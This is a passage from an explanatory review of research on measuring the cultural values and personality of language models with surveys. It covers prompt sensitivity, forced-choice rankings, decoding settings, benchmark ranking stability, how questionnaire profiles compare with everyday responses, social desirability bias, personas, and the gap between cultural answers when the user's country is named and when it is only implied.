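| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

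Changing the number of points on the scale did little. Asking for reasons had a very large effect on long-term orientation and almost none on power distance, so nobody could have corrected for it with a single adjustment. (The last column also has an oddity: 0.298 isn't significant while 0.283 is. With unequal numbers of answers, the formula above gives an effect even when the two averages are identical, which may be why.)

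Switching between the three roles does not seem like a trivial change, although the researchers treat it as one. Only the hiring manager's prompt mentions working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A manager there could sensibly prefer a candidate who thinks long-term, and the role made the most difference to answers about long-term orientation. Prompt sensitivity means that answers change when the meaning stays the same, so reversing the answer options is a clearer example of it than changing these roles.

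The ratings also may not measure values. GPT-4o's restrained version of a letter may be duller than its indulgent version, so a model could rate the indulgent one higher just because it is livelier.

### Choosing whose life to save

A finding can also disappear when the answer options change. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving lives in different countries, and the models had to pick one side each time. It reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

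*Randomness, Not Representation* repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and the same 11 countries, testing every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale from "strongly prefer" one option to "strongly prefer" the other, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. The paper then added a fifth point in the middle, "no preference". GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

The researchers conclude that the forced choice largely produces the ranking. A defender of the earlier study could reply that the midpoint gives GPT-4o a safe stock answer, and that only a forced choice can show which way it leans. Both readings fit the data. If GPT-4o had no lean, its forced choices should have roughly cancelled out across pairs and orders, and they didn't. But a lean that vanishes once "no preference" is available is weak evidence for values as deep as the original study claimed.

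Which format predicts better probably depends on the task. If someone asks GPT-4o whether some nationalities' lives are worth more, it can answer that they aren't, so the five-point scale is the closer match. The forced ranking might matter if a charity asked GPT-4o to rank ten equally urgent cases from different countries, because any ranking has to put one case first. The experiment doesn't test either situation. It also averages ratings, while the original study estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another, so the experiment checks the general finding but doesn't replicate the study exactly.

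### Few dimensions and steered answers

Some benchmarks cover only two or three topics but draw conclusions about a whole culture. To test whether this is justified, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

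With only a few dimensions, agreement with the full grouping was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were included, but some of that rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions contain most of the full data. Human data from the same countries gave a similar curve, so the low agreement comes at least as much from Hofstede's dimensions, which describe different things, as from the models. The experiment also gave each model only 13 of the 65 countries to play, so differences between models are mixed up with differences between countries. Still, the human result alone shows that a test of individualism can't replace a test of the other five dimensions.

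The last experiment returns to cultural prompting. The models answered the GlobalOpinionQA questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries, and the team calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{average distance between models' and people's answers}}{\text{average distance between the answers of different countries}}$$

A handwritten instruction gave a ratio of 6.14. A prompt with worked examples, tuned by the DSPy software on half the questions, lowered it to 1.94. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. By this measure, the answers of people in another country are a better guide to what Jordanians think than the answers of a model told to respond as a Jordanian.

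This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country usually brought models closer to it. They compared a model's answers with and without the instruction, whereas this ratio compares the instructed answers with real people's, so a model can improve a lot by their measure and still be far from real people's answers.

The ratio probably also disadvantages the models. A model must pick one of four options, which convert to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while a national average can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55. They are 0.10 apart, but the option nearest to either average is about 0.12 away. Any single answer, including one from a real citizen, is therefore further from either average than the countries are from each other. This could explain a ratio somewhat above 1, but hardly one of 6.14.

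The researchers don't regard survey-based tests as fundamentally invalid. They recommend that evaluators register their methods before collecting data, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can try several formats and publish the one with the neatest result.

### Noise compared with the spread between models

A shift of 0.114 is large next to the differences between countries. Whether it is large enough to spoil a ranking of models is a separate matter, because that depends on how far apart the models are. Nguyen and Ahmad designed the noise check described earlier for this purpose. Written as a formula for model $m$ and question $q$, their noise-to-signal ratio is

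$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The numerator is the spread over repeated runs plus the spread over rewordings, and the denominator is the spread between the models' average answers. The 30 rewordings combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The neutral tone comes from the original map study. The friendly tone adds phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the tone labelled "combative" tells the model to answer "directly and decisively".

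Take a model whose answers vary by 0.2 between runs and by 0.5 between wordings, on a question where the models' averages have a spread of 0.6. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.5)/0.6 = 1.17, so the answer counts as too noisy. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, statisticians would normally add their squares and take the root:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2}}{0.6} = \frac{0.54}{0.6} = 0.90$$

With the root of the summed squares, the same answer passes. The root can never exceed the plain sum, so the plain sum always flags at least as many answers. The plain sum produced the 42% quoted earlier (49 of 117 model-question pairs). Applying the root to the rounded values in Nguyen and Ahmad's full table flags about 37 pairs, or 32%.

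The paper defends the plain sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise. Overestimating the noise makes it harder to call an answer reliable, but it also makes it easier to support the claim the paper emphasises, that many answers are unreliable. The sum may also count some noise twice. The paper says in one place that the commercial models' reworded prompts were run at the default temperature, and in another that they were run at zero. If they were run at the default, the differences between wordings already include some of the randomness between runs. These problems don't show that the benchmark is sound, since 32% is still a lot of unusable answers.

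The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, compares models only with one another and uses no human data. If national averages on the question in the invented example have a spread of 2.5, the noise of 0.7 is too large to rank the models but only 28% of the spread between countries, so the answer may well be precise enough to tell Egypt from Sweden. Noise can also be small enough to rank the models but too large to tell countries apart. A ratio above 1 therefore undermines claims about the order of models, but a claim about which country a model resembles needs a yardstick like the 0.114.

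A low ratio can be misleading. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one for 25 of the 29 other wordings. Its ratio on this question is still only 0.57, because the other models disagree so widely that its own changes are small by comparison. (The full table also shows Phi3-Mini's answers to this question varying by more than a point, although it is listed in the text among the models that always answered 10.) Claude's ratios are minimum values, since the set-up recorded no variation between its runs.

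Tone alone moved some models a long way on the values map. Qwen2.5-3B shifted by at most 0.11 units, but Mistral-7B shifted by 2.41. That is almost exactly GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study when the prompt didn't name a country. On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed models towards self-expression and secular values. This shift is worse than random noise because averaging over more prompts in the same tone won't remove it.

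The larger model did not do better either. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini, given the same prompts in the same period, had one on only two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that larger models may hedge or rephrase a numerical answer in ways their software misreads, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Sometimes a single phrase changed how noisy a question was. The pair first asked about "the role of God" because the Arabic-focused model AceGPT-7B tended to refuse the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" With the new phrase, the question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. With the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the question dropped to sixth place. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so it has no position on the map, though ordinary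 users might still get plenty of value-laden text from it.

### Sampling and reasoning

Even when the wording is fixed, the researcher has to decide how to generate the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely piece, while sampling selects one at random, giving more likely pieces a better chance. Chat services generally use sampling, but many survey studies, including the original map study, used greedy decoding because it takes little compute and gives repeatable results.

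Libovický compared the two methods on four small open models, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. The table shows the average squared distance between each model's answers and those of Americans on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. On this measure, Britain and the United States are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
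|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Mistral's close match with Americans, the 0.022 mentioned earlier, depends on sampling. With greedy decoding and the same reasoning prompt, the model is much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

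The order of the models changes too. Qwen is closest to Americans in the first column and furthest from them in the next two. The first column's rank correlation is -0.4 with the second and -0.8 with the third. Four models are too few for these correlations to mean much by themselves, and some of the gaps are tiny. But the model closest to Americans is Qwen, Mistral or Llama, depending on settings that most papers mention only briefly or not at all.

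Libovický recommends sampling with reasoning, partly because chat responses are usually longer than a single number. He also found that a stable average needs about 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies drew between one and ten. These changes make the measurement steadier and somewhat more like ordinary use, though the user's messages are still questionnaire items.

### Rankings that partly survive

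The strongest support for closed-format scores comes from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose designers expected absolute scores to change. *GYROval* tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight Russian systems. It uses 224 short scenarios instead of survey questions, each with two defensible courses of action. Half the scenarios set obedient against emancipative values, and the other half set sacred against secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor emancipative or secular values.

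The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging what somebody else did. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged other people, a gap of 0.224. The share also varied by theme, with a gap of 0.207 between science, the lowest, and family, the highest. A score of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of scenarios behind it.

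To see whether the models kept their order, the team used Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical. For $m$ random rankings it averages $1/m$, so a W of 0.5 is pure chance with two rankings but better than chance with four. It converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

| What changed | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, emancipative | W, secular | Average rank correlation, emancipative / secular |
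|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.97 / 0.99 |

Every W is clearly above chance, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds while the scores shift. That is fair for language and temperature, but the average correlation across roles on the secular axis is 0.35, which is weak. Each role has its own scenarios, so even perfectly consistent models would change rank a little. The team estimated that the highest correlation one could expect there is 0.56, and the observed average is 62% of that.

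The top and bottom of the ranking changed least across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-Lite, a small Russian model, rose from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 4th to 18th on the secular one. The role also affected some models' scores more than others. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest and lowest role was 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max. A company choosing between two mid-ranked models for an agent would learn little from their scores as advisers.

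*GYROval* found less instability than other studies did, but it mostly tested different changes. Every question has two options in a fixed order, and there is one prompt template, so it did not test the effect of reversing the options, changing the tone or offering a neutral answer. Results also differ where the studies overlap. In *GYROval*, temperature hardly mattered, and switching on reasoning changed only 3% to 10% of choices in the five models tested, whereas sampling and reasoning greatly changed the results of Libovický's small models. One likely reason is that the overall scores of *GYROval*'s 20 models are widely spread, from 0.551 to 0.839, so each model's score can shift somewhat without changing its rank.

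### From stable rankings to free text

A ranking can be stable because the models differ in their values, or because they differ in some response habit that the answer format rewards each time. The latter is hard to dismiss for *GYROval*, because the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the team's software could identify it. The second option is also slightly longer and more hedged on average. A model that tends to choose second options, or cautious phrasing, would look emancipative in every role and theme, in both languages and at any temperature.

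In an invented case, models A, B and C would choose the emancipative option 50%, 55% and 60% of the time if the order of the options were balanced. When the emancipative option always comes second, A's preference for second options adds 20 points and B's adds 10, while C has no such preference.

| Model | Balanced order | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 65% | 55% |
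| C | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the second role, every score drops by ten points. The ranking is A, B, C in both roles, so Kendall's W is 1. When the models answer in their own words, there is no second option to prefer. If the balanced figures reflect what they would write, the order is C, B, A, and the rank correlation between the benchmark and the free answers is -1.

Nobody knows whether the 20 real models have such habits. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but they have no record of how large the pilot was or which models it covered. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped, which would remove the preference for second options as an explanation. The larger difference would remain, because a model in a benchmark scenario is given two courses of action and has to choose one. A user who asks how to handle a quarrel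 with her father doesn't list options, so a model can recommend a compromise, ask what happened or never mention obedience.

Like Tao and colleagues, Libovický warns that a model's survey answers may not match the values it expresses in other text. *STONIC* (2026), cited by Didenko and colleagues, compared the same open models' questionnaire answers with their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation was practically zero (0.04, n = 14). This is a comparison across formats, but it concerns the order of values within a model, so it doesn't refute a ranking between models. A cross-format comparison for *GYROval* would require the same 20 models to answer the 224 scenarios without seeing the options, and readers who don't know the benchmark scores to judge which way each answer leans.

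## Questionnaire profiles compared with responses to everyday queries

A questionnaire can rank a model's values, for example with benevolence first and power last. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same ranking appears in the responses a model favours when people ask for advice or help. The results here come from the study's 2026 revision, which covers eight open models: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), Qwen 3 (30 and 235 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). All came out in 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

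For most of the eight, the two orders differ a lot. Part of the difference may come from how the team measured everyday responses.

### Real questions with labelled answers

The everyday queries come from *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark by the same research group. Han, Choi and colleagues began with about 1.1 million texts from four sources: two collections of messages that people had sent to chatbots, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. They used fixed rules, GPT-4o-mini and their own reading to select 26 queries from each source, 104 in all, that could bring out many different values. The queries are real but not a typical sample of what people ask, since about half touch on philosophy or ethics and only 5% on technology.

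GPT-4o then wrote five short responses to each query, for a total of 520 query-response pairs. The team had first told it to write responses that expressed a particular value, but only about 11% matched the intended value. So they asked for varied responses instead, then identified the values each one appealed to.

To label the responses with values, the study recruited 681 people online, who filled in the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. About 46 of them read each response and rated how similar it was to their own thoughts on a six-point scale. A response was labelled "conformity", for example, if people who cared more about conformity also tended to identify more with the response, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30. This method produced 286 value labels.

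One letter comes from a student whose best friend has started using drugs. A response that suggests bringing in a trusted adult correlates with conformity at 0.53, which makes sense. Other labels are hard to guess. When a user asks what to do about feeling lonely, a response that recommends getting back in touch with family and old friends correlates with achievement at 0.49 and with benevolence at -0.34.

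Some of the benchmark's 286 labels are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a response unrelated to a value will still reach a correlation of 0.30 about 2% of the time, so the 5,200 combinations of response and value could produce roughly 110 labels by chance alone. Labelling by eye seems to be even less reliable. When Han and colleagues used the same method to check 20 items from each of two older datasets, it confirmed the original labels for one item in the first and two in the second.

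### From probabilities to a value profile

For the main comparison, Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each of the 520 prepared responses, instead of having the models write their own.

Models write in small pieces of text called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the sum of the natural logarithms is about -4.6. A sum closer to zero means a more likely response.

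To score a value $c$, the team first averages the log-probabilities of the responses with that label within each query, then averages over the queries that have at least one:

$$V_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{q=1}^{n_c} \bar{L}_{c,q}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of those queries and $\bar{L}_{c,q}$ is the average log-probability of the responses to query $q$ with the label. The table is an invented example with two queries and two values.

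| Query | Label of the response | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel with a friend | Benevolence | -150 |
| Quarrel with a friend | Benevolence | -170 |
| Quarrel with a friend | Achievement | -155 |
| Free weekend | Benevolence | -130 |
| Free weekend | Achievement | -115 |

Benevolence averages -160 on the quarrel and -130 on the weekend, so its score is -145. Achievement gets -155 and -115, so its score is -135. Achievement therefore ranks above benevolence for this model. Ranking all ten values this way gives the model's everyday profile.

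The real scores are similar in size. Qwen 2.5 72B scores -161.8 for benevolence, a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. No user will ever see one of these exact texts, so the profile only shows which of them are more probable than others.

The prompts also differ slightly from ordinary use. They introduce each query and tell the model to respond naturally and write its "genuine reaction or thought process", which few users would add.

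### How far the profiles agree

The questionnaire profiles come from the models' answers to two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, one with 40 items and one with 21. The team presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the rank correlations between profiles for each model.

| Model | The two questionnaires | Everyday and 40-item | Everyday and 21-item |
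|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | -0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | -0.08 | -0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

On average, the questionnaires agree with each other far better than either agrees with the everyday profile, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The same holds for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Agreement between two personality questionnaires is 0.77, but their agreement with the everyday profile is only 0.26 and 0.11.

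The 0.74 is a generous standard, since the 21-item questionnaire is a shortened form of the 40-item one and shares much of its wording. How well the questionnaire predicts the everyday profile also varies a lot between models. It is a decent guide for Qwen 2.5 72B and useless for Qwen 3 30B, and nobody could have known in advance which model was which. A simple correction wouldn't work either, because most values rank higher in the everyday profile for some models and lower for others. The exceptions are power, which ranks higher in the everyday profile of all eight models than in their answers to the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism, which ranks lower.

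The profiles agree more closely on the highest-ranked values. Benevolence is among the top three values in every model's 40-item profile, and it comes first in the everyday profiles of seven of the eight models. This may have little to do with the models, because they all scored the same prepared texts, and the benevolence score comes from only 11 queries. If the prepared responses to those queries are short or predictable, benevolence will score high for almost any model.

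### Answers that hang together in only one setting

A person answering a good questionnaire gives similar answers to items about the same value. Researchers often treat the same consistency in a model as a sign that it has stable values. Song and colleagues measured this consistency with eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that depends on which value the item is about.

On the 40-item questionnaire, eta-squared, the share of variance explained by the value labels, averaged 0.53 across the models, compared with 0.23 when the labels were randomly shuffled. For the everyday responses it was 0.04, the same as for shuffled labels. Knowing whether a response appealed to people who value tradition or to people who value pleasure did not help predict how likely a model was to produce it.

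The team infers that questionnaire consistency isn't good evidence of stable values. That seems right, but the result also weakens their first finding. If responses with the same label vary as much as random ones, then each value's score is mostly noise from the particular texts used to calculate it. For example, the score for self-direction depends on 11 responses to nine queries. A profile this noisy would agree poorly with even an accurate questionnaire. The low correlations could mean that a model's values differ in everyday use, or that these probabilities hardly measure values at all.

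### Recognising what an item measures

Questionnaire items are easy to see through. One personality item, for example, describes someone with "a forgiving nature", which all but names the trait of agreeableness. The team showed models each item together with the definition of a value or trait and asked, yes or no, whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds all the correct matches and adds no wrong ones. Averages for the four questionnaires ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. For the everyday items, the average was 0.09, which is near chance. (GPT-OSS 20B dropped out because it often gave no answer.)

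Larger models were better at recognising what questionnaire items measured, but no better at doing so for everyday queries. The labels may be part of the reason. Most people would also fail to link a message about loneliness with achievement, for example, though the test had no human comparison group. The difference still matters for predicting everyday behaviour, because a model can tell what a questionnaire is about and answer accordingly, but a request for a wedding speech gives it no such hint.

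If a model can identify what a questionnaire item measures, it can also identify which answer sounds good. In people, the tendency to give such answers is called social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces it to the psychologist Edwards, who in 1953 linked how desirable a trait looks to how likely people are to claim it.

The clearest demonstration that models answer differently when a questionnaire is recognizable comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch. A personality test is hard to recognize from one item but obvious from twenty. When the batch grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's scores rose on the four socially desirable traits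 and fell on neuroticism. The average shift was very large, at 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five items to identify the questionnaire more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items.

Rewording the items made little difference. Reversing them, so that agreement counted against the trait, cut GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. A tendency to agree with statements may therefore explain some, but not all, of the shift.

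A different answer format may reduce socially desirable answers on questionnaires. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada and Furukawa (2026) gave nine models personas with known personality profiles. On rating scales, the models' answers were consistently skewed towards the desirable end. The skew shrank substantially when the models had to choose between two statements that sounded about equally good, and the scores still largely matched the intended profiles.

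The flattering answers may still be accurate. Developers train models to be kind and helpful, so a model that rates benevolence highly may also give benevolent advice. To find out whether recognition inflates the questionnaire results, researchers would need to make the items harder to recognise.

### Disguised items and assistant training

Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the longer value and personality questionnaires. An item about taking risks and seeking adventure became one about someone who signs up for a cliff jump while others watch, and an item about wanting to be rich became one about a growing bank balance and an expensive watch. All eight models then answered the new versions.

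| | Values, original | Values, rewritten | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Consistency (eta-squared) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with everyday profile | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

For personality, consistency fell by half on average, and it fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). For values, it fell in only five of the eight, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The values test was weak because the rewriting barely disguised the values, with recognition falling only from 0.70 to 0.63.

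The drop may also have occurred because the new items add details unrelated to the value. An adventurous person who is afraid of heights would accept the original item but reject the cliff jump. People's answers might therefore become less consistent too, but the team didn't test the rewritten items on people. The added details are a weaker explanation for the better agreement with everyday profiles, although the gains are modest for eight models.

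The second test looks at where the pattern comes from. It compares four base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants. On the original value items, tuning raised eta-squared from 0.42 to 0.61 on average, and it rose in every pair (p = 0.0625, the lowest value four pairs can give with this test). On the rewritten items, the average stayed at 0.45. Tuning seems to strengthen value-specific answers when the value is easy to recognise. The personality items showed no consistent pattern, which is awkward because they gave the stronger result in the first test. Three of the four base models were already well above the chance level of 0.23, so tuning can't be the only source of the consistency, although it may be for Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 0.19 to 0.52.

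Tuning also made questionnaire answers more flattering. Scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 scale points on average. The matching everyday scores rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Tuning did change the everyday profiles, and in much the same way across the four pairs, but those changes didn't match the changes in the questionnaires. A developer who used a questionnaire to check whether training had made a model more benevolent would find clear evidence that it had, but the everyday probabilities wouldn't support that conclusion.

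### Personas

The study also tests whether an instruction that changes questionnaire answers changes everyday responses in the same way. Seven of the models received system prompts assigning them a sex, an age group, a political leaning or a level of education. One prompt told the model that it was 80 years old or older and should "think, behave, and talk accordingly". This method is similar to cultural prompting but doesn't test it directly, because none of the prompts mentioned a country.

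For each persona, the researchers recorded how the ten values shifted from the model's profile without a persona. They compared these shifts with how the same group differs from the full European Social Survey sample of 37,398 respondents. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of shifts have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. It ignores the overall size of the shifts. For example, if older people score 0.3 higher on tradition and 0.3 lower on hedonism, a model that shifts by 0.9 in the same directions still scores 1.

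| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Everyday responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | -0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | -0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | -0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | -0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | -0.42 | 0.35 |
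| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | -0.03 |

On the questionnaires, the models mostly shifted in the same direction as people, but their shifts were more than three times as large relative to the spread of the profile. In the everyday responses, the average match was practically zero. Of 80 individual shifts, 62 went in the human direction on the 40-item questionnaire, compared with 40 in the everyday profile, the number expected by chance.

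In the last column, however, every pair of opposite personas has one positive figure and one negative. Men and women together make up the full sample, so their differences from it are roughly opposite. The pattern would therefore appear if any persona prompt, whatever its content, shifted the everyday profile in the same direction, perhaps by making the model's style more casual. That shift would agree with the difference for one sex and oppose the difference for the other. Because the study compares each persona with the model without a persona, such a shift could hide a smaller, more human-like difference between the male and female personas. Comparing those two directly would cancel the shift.

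An earlier experiment supports the researchers' own interpretation. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas and had it rate the Value Portrait responses on a scale, so the scores did not depend on probabilities. The male persona scored 0.58 higher on tradition than the female one, while among people women scored 0.11 higher than men. The left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 on hedonism, compared with 0.03 among people. The experiment tested only one model, which is now old, but it suggests that personas can misrepresent differences between groups on everyday material, however researchers measure them.

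### Prepared answers and free writing

The main objection to the study is that it measures the probability of five prepared answers rather than the model's behaviour. The model might write a user something quite unlike any of the five.

Song and colleagues checked how likely the candidates were compared with the models' own responses. For each query, they had every model write ten responses and ranked these together with the five candidates by probability. The best candidate had a median rank of 4 out of 15 overall, but the median was 1 for four of the models and between 9 and 11 for the other four. For both Gemma models it was 11, so for at least half the queries, all ten of the model's own responses were typically likelier than any candidate. Length may also explain some of the high ranks. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so a candidate of one or two sentences can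 outrank a longer answer just because it is short.

Response length is also a problem for the profiles. If two responses are equally natural and each token adds -2 to the total, a 60-token response scores -120 and an 80-token response scores -160. That difference of 40 is almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest values in Qwen 2.5 72B's everyday profile.

The team therefore repeated the analysis with the average per token. Agreement between the everyday profile and the value questionnaires fell from 0.31 to -0.04 and from 0.28 to -0.16. Qwen 2.5 72B kept a correlation of 0.55 with the 40-item questionnaire, but Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.45 to -0.27. As the researchers point out, the gap between the two kinds of agreement remains significant either way. But the modest agreement in the first analysis depended heavily on the scoring rule, and since neither rule is clearly right,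 the exact figure of 0.31 shouldn't be given much weight.

The choice of queries can also distort the profile. In the invented example, the model favoured achievement over the average benevolence response on both queries. If the weekend query had no achievement response, achievement would score -155 and fall below benevolence at -145, although the model's preferences hadn't changed. In the real benchmark, each value's score depends on 9 to 45 queries, and the formula doesn't adjust for some queries having more predictable answers than others. The researchers also tried weighting every labelled response equally instead of every query, and the resulting profiles correlated with the originals at 0.92 on average. That helps with queries that have several labelled responses, but it doesn't correct for differences in predictability between queries.

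The team also used 559 of the original raters to test whether questionnaire profiles are related to everyday responses in people. They derived the labels from four-fifths of the raters, then checked whether the questionnaire profiles of the remaining fifth predicted which responses those people identified with. The profiles did predict this, but only weakly (partial correlation 0.06, p = 0.001). The held-out people's ratings also clustered by value, with an eta-squared of 0.084 where chance would give 0.023. The models' probabilities, scored with the same labels, gave 0.022. So the labels carry some information about people's values that the models' probabilities don't reflect.

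The comparison isn't quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people rated responses they were shown and the models didn't. Having models rate the same responses would be a closer match, and Han and colleagues had already tried that with 44 models. The ratings were consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures whether models that score high on one item for a value also score high on the others, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. This suggests that the everyday content alone doesn't remove the consistency, and that much of the loss comes from the switch from ratings to probabilities, although alpha and eta-squared are different statistics and the models were mostly different. The 44 models also tended to put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, even though the items give few clues about what they measure. A model can apparently give agreeable ratings without recognising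 which value an item measures.

Questionnaire scores therefore poorly predict which prepared responses a model assigns high probability, at least for these eight models. The study is weaker evidence about the values in what the models actually write. It describes its score as falling between a questionnaire and free writing, and recommends analysing open-ended answers next. It avoided those because labels that annotators assign by eye are so unreliable, a problem that a study of free text will have to solve first.

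The method also leaves out the most widely used systems, because outsiders usually can't obtain the probabilities that commercial models assign to a given text. Nor can it rank models, because scores from different models, such as -160 and -290, aren't comparable. Testing whether the model with the most benevolent questionnaire profile also gives the most benevolent advice requires a measure of behaviour that works across models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, recommends building such measures from tasks close to real use.

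## Cultural adaptation when the user's country is named and when it is only implied

Cultural values expressed in free text are hard to label reliably. Emergency numbers, currencies and common first names also vary between countries, but a researcher can look up the right answer. These facts make it easier to compare a model's answers when the prompt names the user's country with its answers when the prompt only implies it.

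In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, where most are green, it answered "green".

### The explicit-implicit gap

To measure the difference, the team used questions with two options, one American and one from another country. They asked each question in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" at the start. The explicit-implicit gap is

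$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country named}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{local language, no country})$$

Suppose a model gives the Turkish answer with probability 0.80 when it is asked in English and told that the user lives in Turkey, and with probability 0.55 when it is asked in Turkish and not told the country. The gap is 25 percentage points.

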